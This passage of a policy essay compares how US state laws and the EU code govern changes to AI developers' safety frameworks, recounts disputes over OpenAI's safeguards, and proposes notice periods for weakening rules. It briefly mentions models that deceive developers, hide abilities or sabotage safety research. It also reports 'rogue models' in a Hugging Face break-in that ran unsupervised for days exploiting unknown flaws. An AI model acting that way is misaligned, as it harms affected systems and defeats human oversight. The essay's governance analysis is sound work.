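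| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty when the framework changes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The same | Record how and why it changed, and give the EU's AI Office full access within five business days |
| Advance notice of a weakening | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Content | Ten topics, but the developer sets the standards | The same | Some required elements, but the developer sets most of the levels |

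In California, a developer could loosen its safety framework, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, which might reveal the change earlier. The European code comes closest to limiting how far a company can weaken its framework, because it requires the framework to stay "at least state-of-the-art". This requirement may not help much if all the leading companies weaken their frameworks together.

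The fines are small. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the spring of 2026 Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, at which rate it would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. An investigation could hurt a developer far more than the fine, particularly if it found that the company had misled the public, which both states prohibit.

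Developers can also choose which document the law will bind them to. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for California. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. OpenAI likewise designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the legal document instead of its better-known *Preparedness Framework*. The highest risk level for cyberattacks in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is almost word for word the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI left out the promise to halt development.

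Anthropic has respectable reasons for having two documents. It wants its main policy to concentrate on the most important measures, and legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from its own. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less in whichever document the law enforces.

### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* required at that level. These safeguards were meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

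OpenAI disagreed, saying the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the new model's safety report. It said its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

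OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to commit sabotage. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of completing tasks independently.

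OpenAI also seems to have applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. If OpenAI had treated doubt about autonomy as it treated doubt about cyber ability, it would have applied the safeguards.

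The two sides argued the question in public, but no independent body could settle it with a binding answer. The Safety Advisory Group belongs to OpenAI, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in that July. The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models involved had reached that level. The models had worked for days without supervision and exploited previously unknown flaws. They could clearly work alone for long periods, which also weakened OpenAI's February defence for any later model.

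However, the definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but he acknowledged that the attack might not have included the most severe kind of flaw. OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by a board committee, and would publish a technical report. Thirteen days after Nolan's article, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The critics' concern was therefore reasonable, though the announcement did not settle who had read the rule correctly in July.

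A developer could reduce such disputes by naming an outside referee and setting a deadline for a decision, such as ten days. The stricter reading could apply until the referee decides. Courts often take a similar approach when they read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Defaulting to the stricter reading would give companies a reason to write clearly. It would also let critics cause delays by inventing ambiguities, so the referee would need the power to dismiss weak complaints quickly.

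### A rule for changing the rule

A developer could try to prevent all this by promising never to weaken its framework, but few people would believe the promise, and keeping it might be a mistake. Anthropic, for example, later judged its early rule on autonomous models too strict. If it had made such a promise, it would have had to keep the rule, break the promise, or rely on a strained interpretation.

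A rule for amendments can be easier to keep. The developer publishes the proposed change and its reasons, and any weakening takes effect only after a delay. Suppose a lab could earn $100 million a month by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. Its gain from dropping the requirement is:

gain = monthly revenue × (months until the safeguards are ready − months of notice)

If the notice period is longer than the wait for the safeguards, the gain is zero.

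| Safeguards ready in | Gain if the change is immediate | Gain with three months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $200 million | 0 |
| 4 months | $400 million | $100 million |
| 24 months | $2,400 million | $2,100 million |

The three-month delay removes most of the temptation to abandon a rule just to avoid a short wait. It does little to reduce the temptation when the rule would stop the lab for years, which was the situation Karnofsky feared at Anthropic. The lab can still abandon the rule then, but employees, customers and governments have that time to object or prepare.

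Requiring notice also reduces the problem of time inconsistency. If the lab that promised in January to delay its June release had been required to give three months' notice before breaking that promise, it would have had to give notice by March. A rival deciding in April would then have known whether it could rely on the promise.

A lab's reasons for weakening a commitment matter too, since it could publish a bad excuse and wait. Anthropic says it will try not to make the safety goals in its public roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. A lab could apply this standard to its whole framework and require its board to identify the new evidence, mistake or changed circumstances behind each weakening.

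In an emergency, a delay could be very harmful. For example, criminals might be exploiting a flaw in hospital software that the lab's model could help hospitals repair, while the framework allows only a few approved users to do such work. If each day of waiting causes 2 units of harm, a 90-day notice period causes 180 units. If the notice period also prevents six hasty weakenings over the same few years, each of which would have caused 20 units of harm, it prevents 120 units in total and does more harm than good.

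The result changes if an outside reviewer can suspend a rule within a day. The emergency then does 2 units of harm instead of 180. Even if the reviewer wrongly approved five of the six hasty changes, and each did its full 20 units of harm, the system would still reduce total harm by 18 units. The suspension should expire after perhaps 14 days unless the reviewer renews it, and the lab should publish it as soon as that is safe. The conditions should also state whether a rival's new release can count as an emergency, because that is the emergency a lab is most likely to claim.

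The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European code recommended a similar combination for the code itself. They wanted updates at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that companies could plan. They would also let emergency updates take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

Requiring a delay before safeguards can be removed may also make a lab hesitate to add them. Anthropic might have waited longer to activate its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 if removing them had required months of notice. A lab could avoid this problem by labelling a measure as temporary when it introduces it, and stating when it will review the measure and what evidence would justify lifting it. Removing the measure under those terms would follow the existing rule, so it would need no further notice.

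Routine changes also need a faster route. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring its board to approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. A manufacturer of medical devices that use AI can submit a plan to the FDA describing the changes it expects to make and how it will check them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A lab could get approval the same way to replace an old test with a harder one.

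California and New York now give developers up to 30 days after a material change to publish it and explain why they made it. With a small amendment, legislators could instead require publication at least 30 days before any weakening takes effect, except in emergencies. The requirement would have to cover new interpretations that permit something the developer had previously treated as forbidden, or developers would call their changes clarifications. A developer that adopts a notice period voluntarily should also apply it to changes in the notice period itself, since otherwise it could abolish the notice period and then weaken its safeguards without delay.
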